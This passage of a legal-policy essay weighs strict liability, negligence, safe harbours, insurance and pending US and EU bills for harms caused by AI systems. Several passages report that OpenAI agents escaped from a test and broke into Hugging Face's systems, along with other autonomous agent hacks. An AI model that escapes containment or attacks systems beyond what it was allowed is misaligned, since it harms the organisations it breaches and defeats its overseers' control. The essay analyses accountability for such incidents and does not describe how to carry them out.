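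Over time, strict liability can also change what the developer does, because the developer now has a reason to look for a cheaper precaution, such as one that costs $200,000 and saves $250,000 by halving the risk. A negligence court would also expect that precaution, but only if the victims' lawyers could identify it, and they are unlikely to think of one the developer never tried to invent. The developer may also release the product less widely. If the risk is proportional to the number of users, halving their number halves the expected loss, and companies rarely have to justify how many customers they have under negligence law. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) similarly describes liability as a financial incentive to find risks and build protections before release.

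Strict liability can lead a developer to withdraw a worthwhile product if the developer doesn't receive enough of its benefits. If a product earns $400,000 a year before damages, and damages average $500,000, the developer would withdraw it to avoid the loss, even if users value it at $1 million a year more than they pay. With a million users, the developer could instead cover the damages by charging each of them an extra 50 cents a year, but a company that gives its product away can't do this.

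Who should pay is also a question of fairness. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* doubts that users should bear all these risks, since users include individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise. In October 2026, Sam Altman argued that the benefits of AI justify accepting some misuse, scams and hacks (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the people who are hurt should pay. If the benefits far exceed the harms, there should be enough money to compensate those people.

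### Advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity

American law imposes strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI should be treated the same way. Dynamite can throw debris somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is, and AI developers themselves say that models can break into computers and that guardrails will always be imperfect. Strict liability would spare judges and juries from having to work through cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care would have been, as they must under negligence law. The prospect of paying for every break-in may also do more for safety than voluntary meetings. The law professor Paul Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*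 (2026).

The idea of strict liability goes back to Rylands v. Fletcher, a British case of 1868 in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), an article in The Conversation by the business-law professor Deven Desai, quotes the case's rule that whoever keeps anything "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for the natural consequences of its escape. OpenAI's agents, which escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, fit that description surprisingly well.

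The tiger example often used to explain strict liability can mislead. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), the lawyer and security officer Jack Nelson compares a developer to a tiger's owner who put no lock on the cage. That owner was careless, so negligence law would already make them liable. Strict liability makes a difference when the owner fitted an excellent lock and the tiger still got out.

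A plaintiff relying on this form of strict liability would face several obstacles. Porcaro acknowledges that it traditionally covers physical injury and property damage, not stolen data or financial loss. It also doesn't apply to activities in common use, which is why drivers in most of the United States aren't strictly liable for car accidents. Chatbots may fall under the same exception, since hundreds of millions of people use them. Desai answers that agents running out of control in a company's tests are not in common use. That argument is persuasive in the Hugging Face case, but not for a voice assistant that reads out recipes.

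Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, this kind of strict liability also doesn't protect people who came into contact with the danger to get some benefit from it, such as a visitor who pays to stroke a tiger. Almost every chatbot user fits that description. The liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. In a 1954 case from Washington state, blasting frightened mother minks on a nearby farm into killing their young. The court refused to hold the blasters strictly liable because this was not the kind of harm, such as injury from flying rocks, that makes blasting dangerous. Similarly, strict liability based on the danger of hacking would not cover a seizure caused by a chatbot's voice.

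The doctrine requires a foreseeable danger. A blasting company can foresee that debris will sometimes hit somebody, but not whom or how. Porcaro's proposal would therefore cover unpredictable accidents from a known danger, but probably not harm from a danger nobody had thought of.

### Narrower rules for cyberattacks

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, OpenAI chief Altman has suggested a narrower liability framework that would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc doesn't call the framework strict, so a careful company might still avoid liability. A strict version would have a lot in its favour, because testers can measure whether a model is able to attack a network, the danger has already materialised, and the rule would not apply to the makers of ordinary software.

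But a rule that depends on a measured ability gives developers a reason not to measure it, unless someone independent does the testing. The rule would also suit OpenAI commercially. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that Altman has warned of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from open models. A company that gives away a capable model would find such liability much harder to bear than one with paying customers. The proposal may still be right, but legislators should consider which companies it would put out of business.

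Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to change the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Prosecutors must prove that a person knowingly entered a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official, says in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he wouldn't bring a charge under the current law.

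The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by US senators, would make a developer criminally and civilly liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Senator Hawley argues that agents are products and that whoever makes one recklessly should answer for the damage.

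The bill's advantage is that it spares careful developers, but for the same reason it wouldn't cover a harm that no careful developer could have prevented. The knowledge requirement will rarely protect a leading developer now. As the lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson, only the first company whose agents did this could say it hadn't known they were capable of it. Trials would therefore mostly be about whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is the technical dispute Porcaro wants to keep away from juries. Some Republican senators worry that regulation will make the United States fall behind China. This objection is weaker against a rule that requires only reasonable safeguards than against strict liability.

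Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Like the Hawley–Murphy bill, it would mainly benefit people and organisations that an agent attacks, not the agent's own users.

### Protection for developers that follow standards

Many companies would prefer to keep the negligence standard and add a safe harbour, a rule that protects a developer from liability if it has met certain conditions. Under a well-designed safe harbour, a developer knows in advance what it has to do, and a jury can't invent a new requirement after an accident. This protection matters most for unforeseeable harms, because hindsight bias can make almost anything look foreseeable. Such a rule also rewards companies for adopting good standards early.

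Whether a limit on developers' liability is fair depends on its conditions. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit lawsuits over "critical harms", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that, to be protected, a developer would have to show that it hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. These conditions are weak, because a company that carelessly skipped an obvious test would still be protected if its carelessness fell short of recklessness. Victims of the worst accidents would also lose rights that victims of smaller ones keep.

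Standards can also lag behind what a careful company would do. In 1932, Learned Hand held that tugboat owners could be careless for not carrying radios, even though hardly any tugboats had them, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. American courts therefore usually treat compliance with a standard as evidence of care but not proof. A sensible safe harbour would follow this approach, for example by presuming that a certified developer was careful but letting the victim show otherwise.

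California's SB 813, now law, requires the state to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries, but LaCasse's account of the enacted law doesn't mention this protection.

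### Open models and business customers

Strict liability would be hardest on developers that publish their models' weights. They can't recall a dangerous copy, and because they give the model away, they can't raise its price to cover damages. If a stranger removes the safeguards and uses the model to attack a hospital, a strictly liable developer would pay for a crime it could neither see nor stop. Many would stop publishing. Small companies and researchers who rely on free models would lose them, and so would customers who want to keep private data on their own computers.

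Supporters of strict liability can reply that the hospital suffers the same losses whether or not the model is free. If nobody can charge enough for a model to cover the damage it does, its victims are in effect subsidising it. This argument is strongest for models that can attack networks unaided and weakest for small ones that mostly summarise documents, so it makes more sense to apply strict liability above a threshold of ability than to have one rule for every open model.

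Kahn's article also raises the possibility that strict liability would push AI companies into their customers' businesses. If a developer had to pay for every mistake in the pharmacy's chatbot, it might stop supplying the pharmacy and launch its own medicine service, where it could control the prompts and the checks. That might be safer, but the pharmacy would then be competing with its former supplier.

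In a debate over state liability laws, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier objected that fragmented rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. He also argued that norms for AI are too new for courts to apply existing injury law. Weil (2025) answers in *The Case for AI Liability* that blocking state rules would leave a regulatory vacuum. Frazier's point about new norms is a better objection to negligence than to strict liability, because a court that imposes strict liability doesn't need to know what a reasonable developer does.

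### Insurance and losses too large to pay

A developer can insure against uncertain losses at a predictable cost, but AI makes such insurance difficult. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, describes foreseeability and causation as the main legal problems for insurers, because models can fail in unpredictable ways. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

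Failures that happen together are an even greater problem than failures that are hard to predict. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 pharmacies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If every pharmacy uses a different model, the insurer should expect about ten claims a year, and $20 million in premiums will nearly always cover them. If they all use the same model and any fault affects all of them, the insurer should expect to pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average loss is $10 million a year in both cases, but in the second, one bad year would use up fifty years of premiums.

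Companies also can't lose more than they have. If a developer facing the same $500 million loss is worth only $50 million, its own expected cost is $50,000 a year, so it would refuse a $100,000 precaution that removed a $500,000 risk. Compulsory insurance could correct this, because an insurer that had to pay the full amount would charge for the full risk or insist on the precaution.

No insurance policy covers the largest disasters. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, calls such losses "practically non-compensable". If an AI system killed a million people and courts valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion, about a third of what the American economy produces in a year. If the disaster also destroyed the courts, nobody could sue.

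Weil has proposed that courts should instead award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a model has a one in a million chance each year of causing the $10 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 million. A developer worth $50 billion would face an expected cost of only $50,000. If the same weakness also has a 1% chance each year of causing a minor accident, a penalty of about $1 billion for each minor accident would make up the difference:

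1/100 × $995 million = $9.95 million a year

The calculation requires a probability that nobody knows. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. If the minor accident did $2 million of damage, this penalty would be about 500 times the compensation. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, a commentary published by the legal research institute LawAI, Weil (2026) agrees that existing injury law doesn't adequately deter very large harms and calls for three changes to the law.

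The Future of Life Institute's *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) proposes making frontier developers strictly liable only for catastrophes: 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Strict liability is most justified in these cases, but they are also where a developer is most likely to go bankrupt before paying. The bill would work better with compulsory insurance and a fund that all frontier developers pay into, which is roughly how the United States covers nuclear accidents. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report by an American advocacy group, similarly calls for research into combining approaches to liability for AI agents.

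### Europe's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The proposal was less radical than the later debate suggests, because it kept national fault rules and only made claims under them easier to prove. A court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. If the claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. This would have helped a tenant who lost money because of a wrong answer, whom the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. It would not have helped the woman on the stairs, because nobody was at fault in her case.

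After the agents' attacks in 2026, some legislators wanted to revive the directive. In a debate on 22 October, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over the issue. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that its manufacturer has to pay. She wants a new act that also covers testing and development. Her comparison is fair for known faults, but in most EU countries a charger's manufacturer can use the development-risk defence too. If AI companies were treated like other manufacturers, victims would therefore still bear most unforeseeable harms.

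The Swedish centre-right legislator Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Parts of it don't apply yet, so it is too early to conclude that it has failed. Unlike liability, regulation can also stop a disaster after which nobody would be left to pay. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, also considers the Act sufficient for autonomous agents. Views differ within the centre-right, though. Risto Uuk told Jahangir in an interview that the German centre-right legislator Axel Voss is among those who see gaps in the law, and that Voss has criticised the Commission's enforcement.

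The main weakness of relying on the AI Act is that its fines don't compensate victims. Kokalari also led Parliament's work on the package that postponed the Act's high-risk rules. She can reasonably ask for time to see whether the Act works, but that justifies leaving some victims without a remedy only if regulation will prevent nearly all injuries.

### Which proposals would help a user

Much of the 2026 debate concerns outsiders whom an AI agent attacks. The proposals would affect users very differently.

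| Change in the law | Father given a wrong dose | Woman with an unforeseeable seizure | Organisation hacked by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI as abnormally dangerous | Probably no help | Probably no help | Helps, if courts extend it beyond physical harm |
| Altman's framework | No help | No help | Helps |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | No help | No help | Helps if safeguards were unreasonable |
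| CLAIM Act | Little or no help | Little or no help | Helps |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Only if injuries reach its threshold | Only if injuries reach its threshold | Only after a catastrophe |
| Illinois safe harbour | Could hurt, if his child's injury is part of a critical harm | The same | Could hurt after a catastrophe |
| AI LEAD Act | Helps | Probably no help | Possibly helps |
| Revived AI Liability Directive | Helps him prove fault | No help | Helps it prove fault |
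| No development-risk defence | Little change | Helps | Rarely helps |

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill on defective AI products, would create a federal claim against developers and deployers. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, it would displace state law only where the two conflict. The father would no longer have to argue over whether a chatbot is a product. But Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025), which opposes the bill, quotes a clause that makes developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care", and the woman can't show such a failure.

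The Future of Life Institute's bill might cover everyday injuries if the developer is very large, because it counts harm over any twelve months as well as in a single event. In the hypothetical developer's register, about 100 people a year act on a dangerous dose. With fifty million users instead of one million, about 5,000 people would do so, and if one in ten were seriously injured, there would be 500 serious injuries a year. A developer would certainly object that separate mistakes don't add up to a catastrophe.

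Desai mentions a lawsuit that shows how much these differences matter. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT may have told her to stop taking her medication, which led to her death. A law about hacking would not help them. They don't need a rule for unforeseeable harms either, because any developer can expect people to ask about their medicines.

The most direct remedy for the woman on the stairs is to make developers pay for physical injuries to users even when nobody could have discovered the defect, and to require insurance up to a fixed limit. An EU country could try to do this by excluding the development-risk defence for chatbots. An American state could pass a statute that revives the rule in Beshada for AI products. Either would probably make some developers withdraw useful features or stop giving models away, but fewer would do so if the rule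 were limited to physical injury.
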